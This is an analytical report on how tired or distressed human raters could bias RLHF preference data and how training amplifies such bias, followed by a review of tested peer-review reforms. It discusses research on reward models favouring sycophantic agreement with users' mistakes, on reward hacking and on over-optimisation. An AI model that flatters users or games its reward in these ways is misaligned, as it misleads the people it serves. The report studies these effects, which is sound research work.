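Time pressure could reverse some effects. A hurried rater may prefer a short reply because it takes less time to read, or a long one because it looks thorough. Position could also matter more, since a rater who has stopped reading can just click the left-hand reply. Because time pressure may affect each cue differently, each needs its own test.

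Repeating the padding experiment with two time limits would test whether time pressure increases the effect of padding. If a tight limit increased the effect by half, from 0.56 to 0.84 points, an 80% chance of detecting the increase would require about 2,700 people, each judging one review as in the original experiment. That is roughly six times as many as took part at NeurIPS. Raters can judge dozens of pairs in a day, so a labelling platform could run a similar test with far fewer people. It could also place some padded replies early in a session and others late, to test fatigue separately from time pressure.

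## How far could tired raters shift a trained model?

How far tired raters could shift a model depends on how tiredness changes their choices. If they only guess more often, the feedback gets somewhat weaker, and collecting more labels makes up for most of this. But if tiredness pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, a shift of a few percentage points in the labels could cause a much larger change in what the model writes. Nobody has measured such a shift in preference labels, so any estimate has to combine a few measured numbers with assumptions and numbers borrowed from other tasks.

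### If tired raters guess

Suppose rested raters prefer output A to output B 80% of the time. This is consistent with *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found that raters repeated 68% of their choices. A rater who picks A with probability 0.80 on each occasion would repeat their choice with probability 0.80² + 0.20², or 68%. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally clear.

Now assume that tiredness turns 10% of labels into coin flips. The recorded preference for A is then

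$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. The gap is 1.39 when $p$ is 0.80 and 1.21 when $p$ is 0.77.

Unless every label is a coin flip, raters still pick output A more than half the time on average, so with enough labels the reward model can still learn that A is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a more general version of this argument. Under certain conditions, a reward model that predicts noisy labels well will probably also rank outputs correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong.

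More labels give a more precise estimate of 0.77, but they don't restore the gap to 1.39. They do make up for the lost certainty about which output is better. If a share $c$ of labels are coin flips, the preferred output's lead over 50% is multiplied by $1-c$, so ranking a close pair takes about $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many labels.

| Labels that become coin flips | Recorded preference | Learned score gap | Labels needed to rank a close pair |
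|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.0 times as many |
| 10% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.2 times as many |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2.0 times as many |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 4.0 times as many |

A company might not notice the change. If 10% of labels became coin flips, the share of repeated choices that match would fall only from 68% to about 65%, too small a drop for a study with 75 repeats, like the one above, to detect. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which search raters were also inconsistent, giving a different label to 15–24% of documents that were nearly identical to ones they had seen before. It is unknown how much of this inconsistency comes from tiredness.

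### How reward models cope with wrong labels

Experiments on noisy labels mostly swap the preferred and rejected outputs. A coin flip reverses the original label half the time, so replacing 10% of labels with coin flips is equivalent to swapping 5%.

Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's public dataset after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of its labels. Swapping 10%, twice the share in the example above, lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving when Wu swapped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two similar outputs should halve at 25%, between the two results.

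A reward model's preferences can change a lot while its accuracy changes little. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model reversed its preference on 11% of pairs, though some reversals might happen whenever a developer retrains a model. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The benefit shrank as the labels got worse and disappeared when 50% were swapped. But every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

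Other studies also find that moderate random error does limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its labels were random and 0.757 when half were. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured the effect on the trained language model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points.

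Some datasets may already be close to that steep part of the curve. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. The agreement between crowdworkers and researchers implies only 25% if both groups were equally accurate, and the 39% may include many pairs with no clear right answer. Even so, turning a further 10% of labels into coin flips would raise the noise rate only from 39% to about 40%.

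Which labels are wrong may also matter. The same paper argues that noise concentrates on ambiguous prompts, and tired raters would plausibly guess on close pairs first. When Wu swapped the closest 30% of pairs, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, while swapping the clearest 30% did much less harm. However, this result overstates the effect of guessing, because swapping every close pair teaches the model the reverse of what raters chose, while guessing on those pairs teaches it nothing.

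Developers can also correct for random error if they know how common it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one method for models trained directly on the labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is swapped, the method gives each recorded label a weight of $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and subtracts the opposite label with a weight of $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At 5% swapped, the weights are about 1.06 and 0.06. At 40% they are 3 and 2, so the method magnifies every chance error, and at 50% they are undefined. The method also assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong, which would be false if raters became less accurate during a shift.

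### If tired raters lean the same way

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain may start to prefer different replies, and that this could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, along with a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any such shift, and they describe their numbers as illustrative.

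Let $f$ be the share of labels that raters make in the altered state, and $\delta$ the change in the probability that they prefer A. The average preference in the data moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from raters in that state and the state raises the preference for A by 0.15, the average rises by 0.03. Two equally good outputs would then appear to have a preference of 0.53, and the score gap between them would change from 0 to

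$$\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} = 0.12$$

Both inputs are assumptions, and the result also depends on the raters' starting preference. If 80% of rested raters already preferred A, the same shift of 0.03 would add 0.20 to the score gap, because the gap grows faster as the preference approaches 100%.

More labels don't correct this bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal it either. A reward model that had learned the bias would score slightly better on such a test.

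### How 3 percentage points can become 27

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the starting model writes output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the output's score is $r(y)$, the model with the best balance of reward and penalty writes it with probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The gain is the difference between their scores, and the cost is $\lambda$ times the difference between their values of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. At the best balance no such move helps, so $r - \lambda \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the formula.

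Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes $Z$. The odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$. If tired raters add 0.12 to the score gap and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds therefore rise by a factor of

$$e^{0.12/0.1} = e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive this relationship without choosing a value for $\lambda$, so 0.1 is another assumption. At that value, a 3-percentage-point shift in the labels would lead a model that used to write A and B equally often to write A 77% of the time.

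The amplification comes from the weak penalty. A preference of 0.53 corresponds to odds of 1.128 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training would multiply the model's odds by the same 1.128, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it multiplies them by 1.128 to the tenth power. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the model would always give the answer that most people prefer, however large the minority. The paper proposes a different penalty that would make the model's answers match the mix of preferences among raters.

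Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way. An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1, which training raises to the tenth power, or more than a million to 1. A bias of 0.12 can therefore reverse the order of two replies only if fewer than about 53% of rested raters would choose the better one. It can still change the model's style. Suppose replies with and without bullet points are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. Training will favour the best replies of both kinds, and a bias of this size towards bullet points will multiply the overall odds of a reply having them by 3.3. If bullet points appeared in 10% of replies before training, they would appear in 27% afterwards, but a starting share of 1% would rise to only about 3%.

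### Does training really amplify raters' biases?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of amplification for models that agree with users' mistakes. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average value of $e^{r/\lambda}$ than its correcting replies, where $r$ is the reward score and a larger $\lambda$ means gentler training. If training is gentle, it is enough to compare the average reward scores of the two kinds of reply.

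When training is stronger (a smaller $\lambda$), a few very high scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose 1% of agreeing replies score 1 and the rest score 0, while every correction scores 0.2. Agreeing replies then average 0.01 and corrections average 0.2, and with $\lambda = 1$ training makes corrections more common. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ is about 221 for agreeing replies and 7 for corrections, so training makes agreement more common.

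Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several new replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

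This is good evidence that optimisation strengthens whatever bias a reward model has. It doesn't show that raters caused the bias, because the researchers started from finished reward models and did not examine the people who had labelled the data. The effect can also be beneficial, since the same process made the model more truthful on most prompts.

Reward models can exaggerate a preference before the language model's training begins. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of training data and found that when only one of two replies had structure, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The models they tested ranked the more structured version higher in 89.5% of specially written pairs. Even an accurate reward model can produce this kind of increase. If 65% of people prefer lists, it gives lists a slightly higher score, so a reply with a list outscores an otherwise equal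 reply every time.

Jargon is a clearer case of exaggeration. Raters chose the reply with more jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, only slightly more than chance, but on the specially written pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice more than half the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer replies.

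### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfect optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), it predicts that the model will produce only its highest-scoring outputs. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports on training a small model on maths problems without the penalty. In one comparison, average accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 54.0%, and the paper concludes that the model had not moved far from its starting point. This training used answers that a program could check, not raters' preferences, but the result suggests that limited training can keep a model from changing much even without a penalty.

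Other methods let a bias build up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training in stages, where each stage measures the penalty from the latest version of the model instead of the original. If every stage reaches its optimum, two stages with $\lambda = 0.1$ have the same effect as one with $\lambda = 0.05$. The factor of 3.3 would grow to 11 after two stages and 37 after three.

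Developers also often adjust $\lambda$ during training to keep the model at a chosen distance from the starting model, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains. Random error could then increase the effect of shared bias. In the earlier example, coin flips shrank a quality gap from 1.39 to 1.21. To move the model the same distance, the developer would have to lower $\lambda$ by about 13%, which would raise the bias factor from 3.3 to about 4.

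A reward model's other errors matter too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. In one experiment it describes, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of the two reward models to train the language model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test can reveal quirks of a single reward model, but it would miss a bias that raters share because both halves of the data would contain it.

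Developers may train a model in several rounds with different raters, then add other kinds of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that later stages could dilute or override a bias from an earlier one.

### A thousand raters who count as 48

Large companies may hope that raters' moods and habits average out across a big workforce. That works less well if people at the same site share a manager, a schedule and a set of instructions. The design effect measures how much information this clustering costs:

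$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters per site and $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels of two people at the same site. $\rho$ is the ICC again, but for sites instead of manuscripts, so a higher value now means that the same number of labels carries less information. With 200 raters per site and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. If each of 1,000 raters gives one label, their labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000/20.9).

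With this correlation, a site can count for at most ten independent raters, however many people it employs. Spreading the work across more sites helps much more than hiring more people at existing ones. The same 1,000 raters would count as about 169 independent raters at 20 sites of 50, and as about 526 at 100 sites of ten.

Clustering doesn't change the average shift of 0.03 in the example, but it makes the shift much harder to detect. If 1,000 independent raters are evenly split between two styles, the recorded percentage will typically be off by about 1.6 points. If clustering means they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, the typical error rises to 7.2 points. A company could then easily miss a 3-point shift, or mistake a chance difference between its five sites for a real preference.

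The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has measured it for preference raters. They cite surveys on attitudes and sensitive topics in which such correlations can be substantial. Bing's unexplained drop of 1.5 points, which came mostly from raters in a few countries, shows that large groups of raters can shift together, but it doesn't give a value for $\rho$.

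### A low, a middle and a high estimate

When two outputs are otherwise equal and the shift is small, the whole calculation reduces to one approximation. Tired raters multiply the odds of the output they favour by about

$$e^{4f\delta/\lambda}$$

The effects measured in paid raters give a rough range for $\delta$. The low and middle cases use changes in Bing's 100-point scores, which were 1.09 points per hour of a session and 6.5 points across the day, respectively. In both cases, one point on this scale counts as one percentage point of preference. This conversion is reasonable if the difference between two items' scores has a standard deviation of about 40 points and the change affects only one of the two outputs. The high case uses the preference for structured replies, which raters chose 15.5 percentage points more often than chance, and assumes that tiredness alone adds another 15.5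 points.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from tired raters ($f$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | Assumed |
| Shift in those labels ($\delta$) | 1.09 points | 6.5 points | 15.5 points | Low and middle borrowed from search rating; high measured in preference labels, but not as an effect of tiredness |
| Penalty strength ($\lambda$) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Assumed |
| Average shift in all labels | 0.11 points | 1.3 points | 6.2 points | Calculated |
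| Change in score gap | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Calculated |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.02 | 1.7 | 146 | Calculated |
| Share of outputs with the favoured style, if 10% before training | 10.2% | 16% | 94% | Calculated |

The results range from almost no change to a complete change of style. The high case is extreme because its exponent multiplies three unfavourable assumptions together. Real training would probably change the model much less.

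The shift in tired raters' preferences matters most because its plausible range is the widest. Changing only this input in the middle case, from its low to its high value, moves the odds factor from 1.1 to 3.5. Changing only the share of labels from tired raters, or only the penalty, moves it from 1.3 to 2.8. A developer knows the penalty and could estimate the share of late-shift labels from timestamps, but measuring how much tired raters' preferences change requires a new experiment.

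The effect of ordinary tiredness is probably closer to the low case than the high one. If raters grow more generous, the change mostly cancels out when they compare two replies, and opposite shifts, like those in Bing's day and night sessions, would partly cancel in the average. The shift of 0.15 assumed in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example looks large because it is about as big as raters' entire measured preference for structured replies.

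### What the rater-state hypothesis predicts

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus more on distress than on ordinary tiredness. They suggest distress could affect preference labels in two ways. A worker might move to preference rating after labelling violent or abusive material, or the conversations they rate might themselves be about suicide, abuse or grief. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and the researchers found little direct evidence about preference rating.

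They expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and take longer to suggest practical help. From this they derive five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for such replies grows with their exposure to distressing content.
2. Affected models show the pattern mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions.
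3. Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on those emotional prompts.
4. When users are distressed, affected models offer much more validation relative to practical redirection.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer standard refusals.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Even with those records, researchers would have to rule out changes in the mix of tasks. The other four concern finished models, which could be warm for many reasons, including a company's deliberate choice. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

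The proposed audit gives a model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories, and collects at least five replies to each. Software measures features such as how early validation appears and how often the model suggests outside help. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model, to check whether these measurements are reliable. The pilot can't test whether strained raters changed the model, because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the new comparisons for its preference training.

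## Which peer review reforms have worked when tested?

In trials, shorter deadlines, paying reviewers and early screening by editors all sped up peer review without visible harm to quality. Training, mentoring and reminders have done little to improve reviewers' judgment. Researchers mostly don't know whether any reform makes decisions more accurate, because few trials could measure accuracy.

Boudreau surveyed 52 experiments, all run inside working journals, conferences or funding agencies. He concludes that reforms often change what reviewers do, such as how quickly they reply, but seldom change what they think of the work. This suits a journal that pays reviewers for speed and wants their judgments to stay the same, but not one that trains reviewers to improve their judgments.

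People debating reform often mix up three outcomes: faster reviews, better-written reviews and more accurate decisions. How detailed, polite or hasty a review is doesn't determine whether it recommends the right decision.

| Reform | Faster reviews? | Better-written reviews? | More accurate decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter deadlines | Yes, by about 12 days | No measurable change | Not measured |
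| Cash | Yes, and more reviews completed | No measurable change | Not measured |
| Screening by editors | Yes, decisions came 30 days sooner | Not measured | No clear change in a small trial |
| Training and mentoring | No | Little or no change | Slightly more errors found, perhaps not for long |
| Checklist reminders | Not measured | Almost no change in the papers | Not measured |
| AI feedback on drafts | Not measured | Probably, for reviewers who used it | Not measured |
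| Hiding authors' names | No clear change | Almost no change | No clear gain |
| Panel discussion | No, meetings take time | Not measured | No more consistent than averaging scores |
| Partial lotteries | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Deadlines, cash and public pressure

The best evidence on speed comes from a 2014 trial by Chetty, Saez and Sándor at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which Boudreau describes in detail. Over about 20 months, the journal randomly assigned 2,061 researchers to one of four conditions and sent them 3,397 invitations.

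| Condition | Accepted the invitation | Median time to submit a review |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week deadline | 67.6% | 47.8 days |
| Four-week deadline | 64.1% | 35.5 days |
| Four-week deadline and $100 for meeting it | 72.0% | 27.2 days |
| Six-week deadline, with review times posted online by name | 61.1% | Slightly shorter than with six weeks alone |

The shorter deadline cost nothing and did not significantly reduce the number of people who agreed to review. Paying reviewers saved another eight days. Public posting discouraged some people from reviewing and saved little time. None of the changes measurably affected reviewers' recommendations or editors' ratings of the reviews, and reviewers did not become slower at the publisher's other journals.

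A review takes hours, not weeks, so the shorter deadline probably cut only the time the paper sat unread. Cutting a rater's limit from ten minutes to five takes away working time, so this result doesn't show that people judge well in a hurry.

Cotton and colleagues tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine* in 2023. The journal alternated between two-week periods with and without an offer of $250 for a completed review. About 50% of invitations led to a review with the offer, compared with 42% without it, and editors saw no difference in quality. The journal had to pay for all 206 reviews from the paid periods, though it would probably have received about 175 of them anyway, so each extra review cost roughly $1,600. That estimate is very uncertain, because the true increase could have been close to zero or almost twice as large.

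Plausible ideas for saving time can also backfire. In a 1989 trial at *Medical Care*, staff phoned some reviewers before sending them a manuscript, to avoid wasting time on people who would refuse. It took an average of 44.2 days to find a willing reviewer and get the report with the phone call, and 37.7 days without it.

### Training and mentoring

The largest trial of reviewer training took place at the BMJ. Researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over several months, each with nine major errors planted in it. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008).

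On the next paper, the two trained groups found about three errors and the untrained group found about two. The self-taught group's reviews also scored slightly higher for quality, but the gap was too small to matter to an editor. Six months later, the researchers no longer saw a clear benefit.

Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (84% and 92% in the two trained groups, compared with 76% without training). The papers were badly flawed, so this may reflect better judgment, but training may also have simply made reviewers harsher. The trial included no sound papers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

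Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on review quality. In what is evidently the BMJ trial, trained reviewers found about half an error more out of nine. Cochrane, which specialises in reviews of medical evidence, has little confidence in most of these results because the trials were small and poorly reported. Training also didn't noticeably change how long reviewers worked. In the one trial that measured this, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), they averaged 117 minutes with training and 109 without.

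More personal help has not worked better. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Callaham and colleagues sent low-rated reviewers the scores editors had given their reviews, along with general advice. These reviewers' later reviews got slightly worse on average, while those of similar reviewers who received no feedback got slightly better, though both changes could be due to chance. In a second trial, the researchers also sent an example of an excellent review, again with no clear benefit.

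The same journal then tried mentoring. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Houry, Green and Callaham paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three reviews. Editors later rated the mentored group's reviews at 3.5 out of 5 and the others' at 3.4. The trial had only about 50 new reviewers, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely.

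Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, are more positive about training and list it among the reforms that made reviewers more consistent. They seem to rely partly on the BMJ trial, since they mention better detection of errors and more recommendations to reject. Cochrane's more cautious reading fits that trial better, because the gains were small and may not have lasted.

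Boudreau suggests that training fails because the hard part of reviewing is judging new work under uncertainty, which a short course can't teach. This could explain why reviewers disagree about a paper's importance, but not why they miss most of the errors that researchers plant in a study's methods. Lack of time or attention seems at least as likely a cause of those misses, but the training trials didn't test that.

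### Checklists and simpler forms

Reminding reviewers to use a checklist does almost nothing. In two trials by Speich and colleagues, some reviewers received an email asking them to check whether a paper reported basic details, such as how the researchers had chosen their sample size. Cochrane estimates that the emails raised the share of items properly reported in the papers by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 6).

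Cobo and colleagues (2011) had slightly more success when they gave papers an additional review based on reporting guidelines. The revised papers reported some details better. This may have worked better because someone was specifically assigned to check the guidelines, rather than asked to do so on top of an ordinary review. But this reform requires an extra review, and a more complete paper isn't necessarily more accurate.

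Simplifying the review form may save effort without losing much information. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues report that yes-or-no scores for grant applications were as reliable as a three-level scale. But coarse scales can leave many papers tied near the cutoff, as in the ICLR simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues.

### AI feedback on draft reviews

In the largest trial of a reform, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic feedback on about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, chosen at random. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they could ignore. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

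Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words and the others by 7. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews. The feedback changed behaviour, though reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions.

The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But the reviewers in this sample had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result shows the feedback's effect at its best. Length may also explain part of the preference, because the revisions tended to be longer and Goldberg and colleagues found that people rate a review more highly even when the added text is useless.

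Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise their reviews than those who submitted near or after the deadline. Late reviewers had less time to make changes, and some may also have been less engaged. The system therefore had less effect on the reviewers most likely to have rushed.

Papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown whether decisions became more accurate. If better reviews had led the conference to accept 100 strong papers instead of 100 weak ones, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same. To measure accuracy, the researchers could have planted known errors or sent the same papers to a second committee.

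The system also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers let it do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and a current model could probably find many more factual mistakes in a review.

### Hiding authors' names

About 18 of the experiments in Boudreau's survey hid authors' names from reviewers. They show that names influence scores, sometimes strongly, and that hiding them reduces this influence, but not that reviewers then judge the work more accurately. Reviewers who can't see names find about as many planted errors as those who can, and editors' ratings of the two groups' reviews typically differ by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

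Hiding authors' names from reviewers has had inconsistent effects on decisions. It lowered acceptance rates at the *American Economic Review* but made BMJ reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. In a trial by Nakamura and colleagues, reviewers reassessed real NIH applications with and without the applicants' identities. Hiding identities reduced white applicants' scoring advantage over Black applicants, mainly by lowering white applicants' scores. But the reduction was not statistically significant in the main comparison, which used 400 applications from each group with similar original scores.

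Boudreau argues that names may sometimes help reviewers predict quality, so removing them could discard useful information. Hiding names therefore may not make decisions more accurate, but fairness can justify it anyway. It also takes little effort, so the lack of a measured gain in accuracy is a weak argument against it.

### Does discussion help a panel?

Panel meetings are expensive, and there is little evidence that they make decisions more consistent. In a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, two panels of Finnish grant reviewers assessed the same 65 applications. Two members of each panel first scored each application alone, on a six-point scale. The panel then discussed it and agreed on a final score.

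The researchers compared the panels' final scores with simple averages of the pre-discussion scores. Both methods gave a kappa of 0.23 between the panels. When they divided the applications into fundable and unfundable, the panels agreed on 64.6% of them by final score and 69.2% by average, a difference of only three applications.

The panels' scores differed by at least two points for 26% of applications after discussion, compared with 14% with averaging. However, averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which makes large gaps rarer even if the ranking is no more reliable. The study therefore gives funders a reason to save the cost of meetings, but doesn't show that discussion makes decisions worse.

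Boudreau also cites an Australian study by Clarke and colleagues, in which two panels made the same funding decision on 83% of 60 applications. He considers this much more reproducible than individual reviewers' scores would suggest. But if each panel had funded a fifth of the applications at random, they would still have agreed on 68% of them. Every panel in the study held a discussion, so the result can't show what discussion added.

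People in a discussion may agree more just because they copy each other. Lane and colleagues tested this in two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School by showing reviewers invented scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Reviewers moved their own score away from the invented ones in only 2 of 761 cases. Scores fell by an average of 0.75 points after reviewers saw lower ones and rose by 0.43 after they saw higher ones. The invented scores contained no information about the applications, so reviewers' agreement could rise without a gain in accuracy.

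Lane and colleagues suggest that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does, which would hurt unusual projects. Boudreau points out that reviewers who had already given high scores had little room to raise them. Among reviewers who started in the middle of the scale, the falls and rises were almost equal (0.62 and 0.56). The evidence that reviewers copy each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they copy criticism more than praise.

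Choosing different reviewers seems to change judgments more than most changes in procedure do. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, small random differences in how close a reviewer's expertise was to a proposal changed scores by nearly a point. The experiment doesn't show which reviewers were right.

### Drawing lots among close applications

Under a partial lottery, a funder accepts the clearly strong applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. Boudreau's discussion of trials of review procedures doesn't include a trial of a partial lottery, so the case for lotteries rests mainly on argument.

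The main argument for a lottery among applications of similar quality is that reviewers can't reliably rank them, so luck already decides which ones are funded. A lottery would also save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, and it can't favour famous applicants among those in the draw.

But scores with low reliability can still contain information. In the earlier example, a single reviewer's ICC fell to 0.11 when only the best quarter of manuscripts remained. The average of three reviews would still have a reliability of about 0.27. If a group of proposals were scored this reliably, funding the better-scoring half would select projects about 0.4 standard deviations better, on average, than drawing lots, measured against the spread of quality within the group. This advantage shrinks as the proposals become more similar in quality.

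A lottery therefore makes most sense for a small group of close applications, where little accuracy is at stake. It is likely to save time and treat applicants equally, but not to improve the choices. A funder could test this by deciding some close applications by lottery and others by discussion, then comparing the time spent and the later results.

### Rejecting negligent reviewers' own papers

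Since 2025, several AI conferences have punished negligent reviewers by penalizing papers they had submitted. The computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. A post on the online forum CSPaper reports 82 such rejections among 8,174 submissions at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

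Other conferences have adopted similar rules. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) explains that authors nominated a reviewer for each paper submitted to ICLR 2026, and that the conference could reject the paper if that person reviewed irresponsibly. CVPR's 2026 guidelines allow the conference to reject every paper by a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* describes a milder penalty, under which people who miss the review deadline and don't respond to messages will lose access to the reviews of their own papers.

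The published figures cover only punishments, so they don't show whether reviews improved. Nineteen rejections could mean that few reviewers were negligent, that the threat worked, or that the conference caught only the most obvious cases. Zhong (2026), in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, favours the last explanation because CVPR mostly punished people who had abandoned their reviews. Such a severe penalty needs clear proof, which is hard to get when a review is merely lazy.

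Figures from ICML 2026 also suggest that enforcement catches only some rule-breakers. Zhong reports that hidden watermarks exposed about 1% of all reviews as AI-generated against the rules, and that ICML rejected about 2% of submissions over such violations. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the complete ban admitted using a language model. The 1% and 22.5% figures are not directly comparable, because the survey included people who used AI only to polish their writing.

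In 2025, *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* described these penalties as rarely enforced and their effect at scale as unknown. No later measurement seems to have settled the question. NeurIPS called its 2025 rules a pilot, but a pilot needs a comparison, such as the share of late reviews before and after they took effect.

The penalties also do harm that the counts don't include. Rejecting a good paper because of one author's reviewing makes the decision about that paper worse and punishes co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. The reform improves decisions overall only if the threat of rejection improves enough other reviews.

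### A currency for reviewing

Zhong proposes smaller rewards and penalties, in points that researchers could use across conferences. An ordinary review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and an award for outstanding reviewing three more. Five points would let someone skip a review assignment, 50 would get a paper an additional expert reviewer, and 100 would cover conference registration. Researchers couldn't sell points or give them away. Each submission would also require a deposit of ten points, which authors would lose if the paper was clearly not ready.

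These prices are only illustrations and would need a lot of adjustment. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews that year, or about 4.2 each. Someone who wrote that many reviews each year would need about 24 years to earn free registration from ordinary reviews alone, and more than two years to earn the deposit for one paper.

A reviewer could also lose points if the other reviewers and the area chair agreed that their review was unacceptable. Zhong argues that mistakes would do less damage than they do now, because losing a few points is a much milder penalty than losing a paper. But the system would depend on people's ability to recognise a good review. If they reward length, as in the padding experiment, reviewers could earn bonuses by writing more instead of thinking harder.

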